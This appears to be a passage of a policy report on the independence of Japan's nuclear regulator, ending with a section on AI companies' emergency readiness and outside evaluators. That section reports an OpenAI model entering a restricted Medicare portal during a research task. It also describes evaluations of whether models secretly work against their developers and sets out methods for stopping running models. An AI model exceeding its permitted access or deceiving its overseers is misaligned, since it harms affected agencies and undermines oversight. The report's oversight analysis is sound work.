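The NRA moved fastest on evacuation. By 31 October 2012, six weeks after it opened, it had adopted an inner zone of about 5 kilometres and an outer zone of about 30, much like the zones the NSC had failed to introduce in 2006. But it did not take responsibility for making the local plans work. Critics in 2013 pointed out that the new standards applied to restarting reactors, while nearby towns were still behind on evacuation planning.

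### Complaints about slow reviews

Every reactor had to pass a review under the new standards before it could restart. In September 2014 all 48 of Japan's reactors were still shut down. World Nuclear News, which has ties to the industry, blamed this partly on an awkward relationship and poor communication between the NRA and the power companies. Waiting times also varied widely. Kyushu Electric got approval for the basic design of its Sendai upgrades in fourteen months. Hokkaido Electric, which applied for Tomari Unit 3 in the same month as Kyushu, was still waiting at the end of 2021, although the NRA's standard review period was two years.

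A closed reactor costs its owner a lot of money, and a company cannot plan construction without knowing what the regulator will accept. An interim report on improving nuclear regulation, which followed up on proposals from June 2018, describes faster reviews as urgently needed. It recommends that the NRA adopt efficiency as one of its principles and send companies written questions before review meetings.

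The NRA replied that companies must prove their plants are safe, and that reviews take longer when their evidence is weak. Much of the delay at Tomari was over whether a geological fault on the site could still move. Hokkaido Electric had to find convincing evidence about this, and a deadline would not have reduced the risk from the fault. But this does not excuse a regulator for raising a question late or explaining it badly.

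Openness also caused some of the uncertainty, because companies could no longer expect private assurances like the one TEPCO received about its tsunami estimate in 1994. Written questions sent in advance would help companies prepare without reviving such assurances, as long as the NRA published the questions at the same time.

### Inspectors without free access

In January 2016 the IAEA sent 19 experts from 17 countries, along with five of its own staff, to review the NRA. *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) praises Japan for creating an "effective independent and transparent regulatory body" and the NRA for quickly adding the lessons of Fukushima to its rules on natural hazards and severe accidents.

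This praise deserves some caution because the IAEA had also called NISA independent. The NRA again supplied a self-assessment in advance, and the review again left out emergency preparedness outside the plants. But the team was larger than in 2007 and stayed about twice as long. Its verdict also had more support by 2016, since the NRA was separate from METI and anyone could watch its meetings.

The reviewers were more critical of inspections, because the law governing them had barely changed since the accident. Their leader, Philippe Jamet, called the system "very complex and very rigid" and said inspectors should be able to go anywhere at any time, according to Claims Journal. A Japanese regulator who assisted the team admitted that the 2007 review had raised the same issue and that Japan had never acted on it.

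Insurance Journal (2016) describes the inspections as largely choreographed. Outside the regular quarterly inspections, a company did not have to give inspectors the data or access they asked for. The inspectors mostly worked through a checklist of minimum requirements, which would have made it easy to miss problems like the badly installed relay device at Fukushima Daiichi.

The reviewers also urged Japan to improve its staff's skills. Shuichi Kaneko, an NRA official, compared Japan with the United States when the agency announced its response in April 2016:

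| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 150 | 1,000 |
| Basic training | 2 weeks | 2 years |
| Average on-site inspection per plant each year | 168 hours | 2,000 hours |

The American inspection hours equal roughly one person's full-time work for a year, while the Japanese hours equal 21 eight-hour days. The United States had far more reactors, so comparing the total number of inspectors is not very informative by itself, but the differences in training and hours are hard to dismiss. A company's engineers could easily know more than an inspector with two weeks' training, even if the inspector was completely independent. Kaneko said the NRA would send five inspectors to the United States for training and eventually hire at least 100 more staff.

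### The inspection system of 2020

The Diet amended the law in 2017, and a new inspection system took effect in April 2020. It gives inspectors free access to plants and lets them arrive unannounced. They can concentrate on the equipment and work that matter most for safety, and they grade problems by seriousness, much as American inspectors do. The companies must check their own equipment, and the NRA examines how well they do so.

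An IAEA team returned in January 2020 and welcomed the new powers, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*. It still wanted the NRA to finish its internal management system and supervise workers' radiation protection more closely. The visit came before the new inspections formally began, so the team could judge their design and the preparations, but not their results.

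The team's leader, Ramzi Jammal, also encouraged the NRA to talk more with the industry. In the IAEA's account of the visit, he said that open and frequent contact "does not compromise regulatory independence". That advice is sensible for an agency that keeps records of its meetings. NISA also had frequent contact with TEPCO, but outsiders could not see what the company asked for or how the agency replied.

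### The ban at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant soon became a difficult case for the new system. The NRA had approved the basic design of safety upgrades for two reactors there in December 2017, and TEPCO badly needed the income from restarting them. In September 2020 a TEPCO employee used a colleague's identity card to enter a central control room at the plant. Inspectors later found that intruder-detection equipment had been out of order in several places since March 2020 and that TEPCO's substitute measures were inadequate.

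In March 2021 the NRA gave these failures its most serious rating. On 14 April it prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, so the company could not load fuel and restart a reactor. The ban lasted until December 2023.

The order was costly for TEPCO and unwelcome to a government that wanted the plant running again. But it is weaker evidence of independence than the shutdown at Sendai, because TEPCO had plainly broken security rules, and even NISA had been strict with TEPCO when the company was caught breaking rules.

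The NRA handled the identity card incident less well. Its secretariat learned of the incident in September 2020 but did not tell the commissioners until January 2021. In the meantime the commissioners kept making decisions about the plant, much as NISA's senior officials had supervised Fukushima Daiichi without hearing about the Jogan estimate. The law protects the five commissioners from ministers, but they still depend on their staff to tell them what is happening at the plants.

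## 2022 to 2026: Whether the new regulator has stayed independent

In November 2024 the NRA refused to let Unit 2 of the Tsuruga plant restart. It was the first reactor to fail a review under the 2013 standards. Its owner, Japan Atomic Power, had applied for the review nine years earlier.

The dispute was about a geological fault some 300 metres north of the reactor building. Companies may not put important safety equipment above a fault that could move, and the NRA treats a fault as active unless the evidence rules out movement in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. Japan Atomic Power could not rule out such movement or show that the fault stopped short of the reactor, and the NRA decided that the burden of proof was on the company. Before 2011, by contrast, TEPCO had demanded positive evidence that a large tsunami could start off Fukushima, and NISA had let it wait for that evidence.

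The refusal was costly for the company and unwelcome to a government that wanted more reactors running, so it is good evidence of independence. But Japan Atomic Power was easier to turn down than a company with a good reputation and a well-prepared application would have been. In 2020 NRA staff noticed that the company had rewritten its descriptions of rock samples from boreholes, and the NRA later halted the review twice over the quality of the company's documents.

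### Seven meetings and a split vote

The NRA was more accommodating about the limit on how long reactors may run, which was 40 years, or 60 with an extension. In 2022 Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's government wanted to stop counting the years a reactor had spent shut down for safety reviews or court orders, which would let some reactors keep running more than 60 years after they first started.

Between July and September 2022, NRA staff met officials from METI's energy agency seven times to discuss the change. The commissioners did not take up the subject in public until October. CNIC, which campaigns against nuclear power, revealed the meetings that December. *Shimbun Akahata*, owned by the Communist Party, which also opposes nuclear power, describes them as informal advance coordination. The NRA maintained that its staff had only exchanged information.

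Outsiders could not judge who was right, because the NRA had released no record of the meetings and its rule on publishing summaries did not cover meetings with ministries. The NRA later extended the rule to the ministries that promote nuclear power, a sensible correction, but only after the contacts had leaked.

On 13 February 2023 the commissioners, who normally decide unanimously, approved the new system by four votes to one. Akira Ishiwatari, a geologist, voted against it because no new scientific finding had prompted the change and it did not make reactors safer. He also pointed out that, perversely, the owner could run a reactor to a greater age if the NRA took longer over a difficult review. Another commissioner, Tomoyuki Sugiyama, voted in favour but complained that an outside deadline had rushed the decision.

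The Diet passed the law that May. It moved the limit out of the reactor law and let METI decide on extensions, while the NRA checks each reactor for ageing after 30 years and at least every ten years after that. The NRA had said since 2020 that the length of a reactor's working life was a policy matter, and that its own job was to check whether a reactor was safe at a given age. That position is defensible, since a reactor does not suddenly become dangerous at 40 years, but it does not explain why the NRA had to finish its part on the government's timetable. The pressure came from a ministry rather than a company, so the episode counts against the NRA's independence without showing capture by the industry.

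### The anti-terrorism deadline

In August 2026 the NRA changed a construction deadline after a request from the companies. The 2013 standards require each plant to have a back-up facility, with its own control room and pumps, from which staff could cool a reactor after an attack such as a deliberate aircraft crash. The facility serves much the same purpose as the American B.5.b measures. The NRA allowed five years to build it, but has twice changed when the five years start.

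| Version of the rule | The five years start with | Deadline for Onagawa 2 | Deadline for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The new standards taking effect | July 2018 | July 2018 |
| 2016 | Approval of the reactor's construction plan | December 2026 | September 2029 |
| 2026 | The start of commercial operation | December 2029 | April 2031 |
| Company's expected completion | | August 2028 | September 2031 |

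In April 2019 several companies asked for more time. The five commissioners refused unanimously a week later, according to the South China Morning Post. The Japan Times (2019) supported the refusal in an editorial, although it expected that several reactors would have to stop.

The companies asked again in October 2025, this time for three more years. They blamed a shortage of construction workers and stricter limits on overtime. The commissioners were divided this time, as JAIF's *NRA to Conduct Additional Hearings on Requests to Extend Deadlines* (2025) describes. Some wanted to be flexible, while others warned that allowing eight years instead of five could change the risk and would need a thorough public explanation. Tohoku Electric had just announced that its facility at Onagawa would be twenty months late.

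On 1 April 2026, the NRA approved a later starting point for the five-year period but kept its length. It adopted the final rule on 26 August. Onagawa 2 would otherwise have had to stop in December, Malay Mail (2026) reports. The reactor may now run for five years without the facility, up from two under the old rule. If Tohoku Electric keeps to its schedule, the reactor will run without it for about three years and eight months.

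NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka denied that this was a simple extension. JAIF quotes him as saying that rules which "diverge from on-site realities and become unachievable" cannot work. Of the twelve reactors that have the facility, only Oi Unit 4 met the deadline. This strongly suggests that five years was too short for the work, but it does not show that the rule had failed, because a company that missed the deadline had to stop its reactor until the facility was ready. The public was protected either way, and the company bore the cost of the delay.

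The public consultation drew 152 comments. Some commenters wanted a looser deadline, either seven to ten years or a separate one for each plant. The NRA also rejected these requests, saying that five years from the new starting point was enough, though it did not rule out another change if circumstances altered greatly. Other commenters wanted companies to finish the facility before starting a reactor, and one asked when the NRA had become the power companies' servant. The NRA replied that the facility is a back-up to equipment that every running reactor must already have, much of it portable.

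This is a reasonable argument for a grace period, but the same reasoning was available in 2019, when the NRA refused to move the deadline. The NRA also told the commission that the change made no great difference to safety, because fuel at a reactor that has not yet restarted has cooled enough that the facility is unlikely to be needed. That is true before a restart, but the years the new rule adds come afterward, when the fuel is hot.

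The NRA left out two reactors whose deadlines had already passed, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 7 and Tokai Daini, saying that a second grace period might make companies less eager to build the facility early. But companies whose deadlines are still ahead have now learned that a joint request may get them moved. The NRA will probably have a chance to correct this impression at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6. TEPCO postponed the facility there in February 2025 to September 2031, according to The Japan Times (2025), which is five months after even the new deadline.

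The change also covers a third set of permanent batteries, which every plant must add to its existing two. One commenter objected that the NRA had given no technical reason for delaying the batteries as well. The NRA should have explained this delay more fully, given what happened when the batteries flooded at Fukushima Daiichi.

Two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture are fairly easy to meet here, because the rule moved towards what the companies wanted within a year of their request. The first part, what the public interest required, is harder to establish. The electricity generated may justify a few more years without the facility if the facility adds only a little safety, but not if it is essential for withstanding an attack. The NRA has not published an estimate of the added risk that would help settle this. It did at least receive the request and debate it in public, whereas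 TEPCO's part in wording the 1992 request on severe accidents became public only after the accident.

### The IAEA's third review

The IAEA sent another team to examine the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) from 26 January to 6 February 2026. According to the NRA, the team consisted of 18 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff. The reviewers used the same method as in 2007 and 2016, and judged the NRA robustly independent.

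The IAEA had given NISA a similar verdict, so this one is weak evidence on its own. The review also could not show whether the NRA would resist the government on a matter the government cared about, and the commissioners were still considering the anti-terrorism deadline when the review team left.

The team made 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions. Two of the recommendations concern staff. The team asked the NRA for a full plan to find and keep enough qualified people, and it asked the government to maintain and encourage the mobility of NRA staff and to give the agency more flexibility in attracting, hiring and training them.

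The NRA has a staffing problem. According to its personnel strategy, 46 per cent of its employees are 50 or older, as are 122 of the 178 people who work in inspection. Only 16 per cent of experienced applicants between April 2023 and March 2026 wanted to work in reviews or inspections, the agency's main tasks. The NRA also worries about losing the generation of officials who were serving during the Fukushima accident.

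### The dispute over the no-return rule

The recommendation on mobility soon became an argument for loosening the no-return rule, which stops all NRA staff from moving to ministries that promote nuclear power. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party cited the IAEA when it proposed this change to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi on 8 June 2026. In 2012, while in opposition, the party had insisted that the rule cover all staff.

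Much of the detailed reporting on the dispute comes from *Shimbun Akahata*, which is a party to it. According to the newspaper, the Liberal Democrats also wrote in their proposal that enforcing safety rules must not stop reactors from operating. Taken literally, this would remove the NRA's most important power, but it may only mean that reviews should not keep reactors shut for longer than necessary. Either way, it is odd to pair this with a request to let the regulator's staff move more freely to the energy ministry.

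On 17 June the Communist legislator Tomo Iwabuchi asked Yamanaka about the plan in the upper house. Yamanaka answered that although the IAEA had recommended a change, it would raise concerns about the NRA's independence and needed careful study. *Shimbun Akahata* cites an *Asahi Shimbun* report that the government was considering letting all but senior staff transfer. That would largely restore the early 2012 plan, which covered only seven posts.

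The IAEA's recommendation does not mention the no-return rule. The government could make staff more mobile without changing that rule, by arranging exchanges with foreign regulators, universities, local governments and ministries that have no role in promoting nuclear power. These exchanges would give NRA officials new experience without making them depend on METI for their next post.

Supporters of a change can reasonably argue that young officials may avoid an agency that closes off a large part of the civil service to them. The NRA's figures only modestly support this. Between two and 13 people under 40 left each year over the past decade, which the NRA considers a fairly low rate. The figures don't count people who never applied, but the shortage is worst among experienced engineers for reviews and inspections. Most NRA staff over 40 joined in mid-career, and an engineer who comes from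 a company has little reason to care about a future at METI.

On 2 September 2026 the NRA's commissioners adopted a personnel strategy proposed by its secretariat, according to JAIF. In it, the agency promises more exchanges with other ministries, local governments and private companies, and commits to sorting out the "issues" with the no-return rule and the limits on later employment while protecting its independence. The strategy doesn't change the rule, since only the Diet can change the law, but it puts the question on the NRA's own agenda less than three months after Yamanaka's warning.

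National politics make it harder for the NRA to stay independent. On 26 August, the day the NRA changed the anti-terrorism deadline, a council chaired by Takaichi adopted an energy package that calls for the greatest possible use of nuclear power. *Japan Unveils New Energy Policy Package* (Ohno, 2026) adds that the government expects to replace two to five reactors in the 2040s and 11 to 14 in the 2050s, and wants to "strengthen" the regulatory framework. The NRA had been working on the deadline change for months, so the shared date doesn't show that the government influenced it. But these plans give the government a strong interest in the NRA's next decisions, and the prime minister chooses the commissioners.

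The United States shows how quickly a government can change a regulator that other countries used to copy. In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to speed up licensing and rewrite its rules. The next month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* sets out changes that cut routine inspection hours at reactors by 38 per cent. The commission justifies the cut by pointing to the industry's improved performance, but it also cites the order. *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the commission has since proposed to drop the duty to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. In September 2026 the commission also proposed a broad overhaul of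 its reactor rules. Some of these changes may be sound, and one radiation physicist told Brumfiel that the duty had forced companies into ever stricter measures. But the pressure came openly from the president, and restrictions on staff careers would not have stopped it. Japan's NRA is better protected because the prime minister cannot dismiss a commissioner over policy, though a majority in the Diet can rewrite the rules the NRA works under.

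### Engineers on loan from the industry

Politicians argue about officials who might move to METI, but the NRA already takes in employees from the companies it regulates. They come on secondment, in which a private employer lends someone to the state for a fixed period. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) finds from government data that the number of people on secondment has risen a lot since 2012, although CNIC concedes that they are not a particularly high share of the NRA's 1,064 employees. Some of them come from power companies and their subcontractors, and they work in licensing, research and the regional offices.

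The rules bar engineers on loan from power companies from work that involves their own employer and from posts in which they could approve its applications. This prevents the most obvious favours. But an engineer from one power company may still help to review another, and the companies often want the same thing, as they did with the anti-terrorism deadline. Engineers on loan also normally expect to return to their employer. The no-return rule was meant to remove this kind of incentive, and it is strange to apply it strictly to returning to METI but not to returning to a power company.

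CNIC does not show that any seconded employee has influenced a decision, and the secondments bring in knowledge the NRA badly needs. A fair compromise would be for the NRA to publish each seconded employee's home company and the reviews they work on, so that others could look for a pattern.

The personnel strategy raises a similar question about permanent staff. The NRA will consider posting experienced recruits to regional offices connected with their previous jobs, while taking care to avoid cosy relations or excessive interference. A former maintenance engineer may well notice things at a plant that a career official would miss, but may also have friends among the people being inspected.

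In a May 2026 presentation, FoE Japan, an environmental group that opposes nuclear power, says that the NRA repeatedly meets the Atomic Energy Association, an industry body, but never meets its critics. "Never" seems too strong, since one opponent of the new anti-terrorism deadline described a meeting at which citizens and NRA staff clashed over the facility. But the complaint has some merit, because industry groups can afford to send engineers to every discussion and residents cannot.

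Contact with the industry does not always weaken safety. In 2026 the NRA proposed to review earthquake and tsunami hazards at a new reactor before reviewing its design, as the industry had asked. Iwabuchi accused the NRA of doing what the companies it regulates want, and Yamanaka replied that the standard would stay the same. Yamanaka has the stronger argument. A company that learns early how strong an earthquake to plan for may waste less money, and residents are no less safe as long as the NRA estimates the earthquake's strength correctly.

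### How Chubu Electric chose its earthquakes

The NRA misjudged the earthquake hazard at the Hamaoka plant. Hamaoka is on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, near the Nankai Trough, where seismologists expect a very large earthquake. Its owner, Chubu Electric, applied to restart Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015. The NRA had to decide how much shaking the reactors should be able to withstand.

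Engineers estimate this by simulating earthquakes on a computer. Nobody can predict exactly how a fault will break, so each simulation includes random numbers, and running it again gives a slightly different wave. Chubu told the NRA that it ran each simulation 20 times and used the wave closest to the average. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Chubu actually had a contractor pick favourable results from more than 1,000 waves, and sometimes from nearly 30,000.

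An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose that the simulated shaking averages 1,000 gal and that single results typically differ from this by about 200 gal. The average of 20 results will then typically differ from 1,000 by:

200 ÷ √20 = about 45 gal

A company that simulates only one set of 20 waves will therefore probably report between 900 and 1,100 gal. A company that simulates 1,000 waves can choose among 50 sets, and the lowest of the 50 averages will usually be near 900. With 30,000 waves it can choose among 1,500 sets, and the lowest average will be near 850. Every wave in the chosen set comes from a real simulation, and the submitted wave is close to the set's average, so a reviewer who sees only those 20 waves will find nothing wrong.

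From about 2018, Chubu's staff went further by first choosing a wave that was not the average one, then selecting 19 others to make it look average. This gave them even more freedom because they no longer had to wait for a convenient set. Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026) explains that lower shaking estimates meant cheaper reinforcement and less construction time.

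In September 2023, after reviewing the application for more than nine years, the NRA broadly accepted Chubu's figure of 1,200 gal.

### The tip-off

The NRA learned of the fraud in February 2025 from an outside informant and began questioning Chubu in May. Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026) reports that Chubu's fraud after that point affected 69 of the 225 data sets under investigation. The NRA suspended its review in December, and Chubu disclosed the affair on 5 January 2026. Three weeks later, NRA inspectors entered the company's headquarters in Nagoya to examine records and interview employees. The IAEA's team began its review of the NRA on the same day, by coincidence.

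The NRA handled this case much better than officials had handled Kei Sugaoka's tip-off about Fukushima Daiichi. Those officials left the inquiry to TEPCO and took two years to make the case public, while the NRA sent in its own staff and took eleven months. The NRA could have been faster, since the company could have tidied its files in the months between the first questions and the inspection. By July 2026 the NRA suspected a cover-up, and Yamanaka said he felt there had been "malicious intent".

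In September 2026 an outside panel appointed by Chubu confirmed that the company had manipulated the data for years. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data* reports that the panel did not link the president, Kingo Hayashi, or the chairperson, Satoru Katsuno, directly to the manipulation. But senior managers had made an early restart a main business target and harshly reprimanded the team responsible over the slow review. Both men resigned, and the company withdrew its applications for Units 3 and 4.

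People who want the NRA to speed up its reviews usually complain that slow ones waste money. At Hamaoka, a slow review combined with impatient managers also gave employees a reason to cheat. A faster review might have reduced that pressure, but it would have given the NRA even less time to find the fraud.

### An independent regulator with the company's data

The Hamaoka case is not evidence of capture. Nobody has shown that the NRA wanted a lower figure or was lenient with Chubu, and it acted firmly once it knew. A company can deceive even an honest and independent regulator. The case fits much better with McCarty's account of regulation, in which officials depend on a company for what they know. The Diet made the NRA independent of METI in 2012, but Chubu still ran the simulations and chose which results the NRA saw.

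NRA staff caught Japan Atomic Power's changes to its Tsuruga borehole records because they could compare the new version with an earlier one, but at Hamaoka they had only what Chubu had prepared for them.

The NRA could have asked the contractor for every simulation it had run, which would have exposed the thousands of unused waves. It could have chosen the random numbers itself before Chubu ran anything, which would have left the company with nothing to select. The NRA's own engineers, many of whom came from the technical body it absorbed in 2014, could also have repeated the work. In the invented example, the average of 500 independent simulations would typically be within about 9 gal of the true figure. A company's result of 900 gal would then look doubtful, and similar gaps for several different earthquakes would be very hard to explain by chance.

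These checks take money and expert time, and the NRA cannot repeat every calculation in an application. It could repeat a few, chosen without warning, and concentrate on the figures that determine how much a company has to spend. Even a small chance of being checked would help deter employees from selecting an earthquake scenario because it suits the company.

The NRA has so far focused more on punishment. It sent the other nuclear companies a notice about the accuracy of their applications, and in May 2026 it decided to consider criminal penalties for false statements in them, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Mulls Criminal Penalties for N-Plant Data Fraud* (2026). The threat of prosecution might deter the individuals who prepare the data, who until now have mostly risked only embarrassing their employer. But prosecution depends on someone discovering the fraud, which at Hamaoka required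 an informant.

Other data may have similar problems. FoE Japan says the NRA did not check the original measurements when it assessed how much the steel of Takahama Unit 1's reactor vessel had weakened with age. The claim comes from people who are in court to close old reactors, and the measurements may be accurate even if the NRA did not check them. After Hamaoka, though, the NRA has good reason to check the originals.

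Chubu intends to reapply for Units 3 and 4 after it reorganises. The NRA will then have to decide how many of the company's simulations to rerun itself.

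## 2025 to 2026: Who checks AI companies' emergency readiness, and on what terms

Like Chubu Electric, AI companies hold most of the evidence an outsider would need to judge whether their systems are safe. Outside checks on these companies are new, and nearly all concern how a model behaves. Much less of this checking covers whether a company could stop its models in an emergency, or what would happen to the people who depend on those models if it did.

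### What readiness consists of

AI emergency readiness is the demonstrated ability to halt AI systems quickly and keep essential services running without them. A written plan does not demonstrate that ability. TEPCO had a severe-accident manual, but its procedures depended on operators still being able to read their instruments.

A large AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which computers load to answer requests. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run many copies of a popular model at once, often in data centres that belong to someone else. Some copies work as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and have permission to use other software. Readiness in an emergency has four parts:

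1. stopping the model wherever it runs;
2. cutting off its access to other systems;
3. notifying the authorities;
4. keeping services going without it.

To stop a model, staff need an up-to-date list of every copy. They also have to disable the software that automatically restarts failed programs, and then check that nothing is still running. Suppose a model runs at 20 sites, and the stop command has a 98 per cent chance of working at each. The chance that it works everywhere is:

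0.98²⁰ = about 0.67

The model would therefore keep running somewhere about one time in three. That estimate assumes the sites fail independently, as Japan's planners assumed emergency generators would. If all 20 sites depend on one login system and that system is down, staff may be unable to stop the model anywhere. The developer also cannot stop copies on other people's computers if it has published the weights or someone has stolen them.

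After an AI agent stops, some of its digital keys can stay valid until they expire, and programs it installed on other computers may keep running. Staff can clean this up only if they have a record of what the agent could reach and what it did there.

Unlike a reactor, an AI model produces no decay heat after it is stopped, so the main danger is to the people who were relying on it. A hospital that uses a model to pick out urgent test results needs enough staff who can still do this by hand. The developer cannot provide them, just as TEPCO could not evacuate the towns around its plant. The developer also has a reason to hesitate before stopping a model, because an unnecessary shutdown would cost its customers money and might harm someone.

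### The Medicare portal

OpenAI handled notification badly in 2026, although it sounds like the easiest of the four. On 18 June, one of its models was researching the cost of public healthcare when it entered a restricted part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the responsible agency, Services Australia, until 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly called the breach a "hack".

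The damage seems to have been small. The portal publishes health statistics, and OpenAI says the model reached only aggregate figures and internal file names. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that Albanese also alleged that the model wrote files to an internal server, a claim investigators were still examining that September. Neither side had found evidence that the model reached patients' records.

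Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. The 84 days include any time OpenAI took to notice what its model had done, so they do not show how long the company knowingly kept quiet. But slow detection would also be a failure of readiness, since a company cannot warn anyone about an incident it has not noticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that point to delays and worries in Canberra as well. A warning is of little use unless the government knows who should receive it and what that person should do.

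### METR's staff at Anthropic

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a model or using it internally. Some evaluators did get earlier access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early versions of its o3 model.

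In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. The company therefore lets outsiders see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

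春夏冬 (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR employees have company hardware, workspace and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They do not see customer data or legally privileged material, and normally do not see how the models are built. They work separately from METR's other staff so that one company's secrets do not reach another.

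Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can demand the removal of information in certain categories and makes the final decision on what belongs in them. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. This is a real protection, but readers must still trust METR's description of evidence they cannot see.

In a November assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than its October terms gave it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. They could still publish their main conclusions about risk. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that,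 apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the November redactions, since details of how to speed up AI research are valuable to rivals, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

Anthropic also hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's definition of independence excludes evaluators who depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing this contract, but the people doing the evaluations may have a lot to lose if it ends. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from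 a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and publication. Each assessor has its own subject:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice.
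- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also plans a second assessment of how OpenAI monitors its models.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's terms at OpenAI are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models, which Transluce says is not comparable to an employee's access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for further access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full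 findings. That committee can also hear complaints, which lets Transluce appeal above the managers it is assessing, but not to anyone outside OpenAI.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule prevents mistakes based on office gossip, but it lets OpenAI decline to confirm something awkward, in which case Apollo may report that OpenAI declined.

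The narrowed pilot might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than an outside check.

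### An auditor by New Year's Eve

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

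Oddly, the companies may hire their auditors a month before there are any minimum standards to audit, and they will write those standards themselves. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding". The accord could still become useful if the auditors publish their findings. Japan's voluntary severe-accident programme also could have become useful, until NISA stopped collecting the nuclear operators' risk assessments.

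### Public bodies and laws

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and pays for its own work, so it has no financial reason to please a company. But it cannot legally demand access to a model. Its position is almost the reverse of NISA's, which had legal powers but little independence.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act imposes safety duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code agrees to use independent outside evaluators, unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified evaluators. It must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office within two to fifteen days of learning of them, depending on the harm. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been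 able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can evaluate a model itself, fine the company, or order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for reporting but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Neither law requires an outside audit.

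These laws probably would not have helped Australia much. The reports go to officials in California, New York or Brussels rather than to the government whose system a model has entered. California's definition of a critical incident also mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the Medicare breach caused no known physical harm.

| Check | Who appoints | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Access | Who may redact or delay | Do findings bind? |
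|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic is discussing partial self-funding by nonprofit evaluators | Contract between the two | Like an employee's, with exceptions | Anthropic may redact set categories | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Agreement between the two | More limited than METR's | Anthropic, with broader rights than over METR | No |
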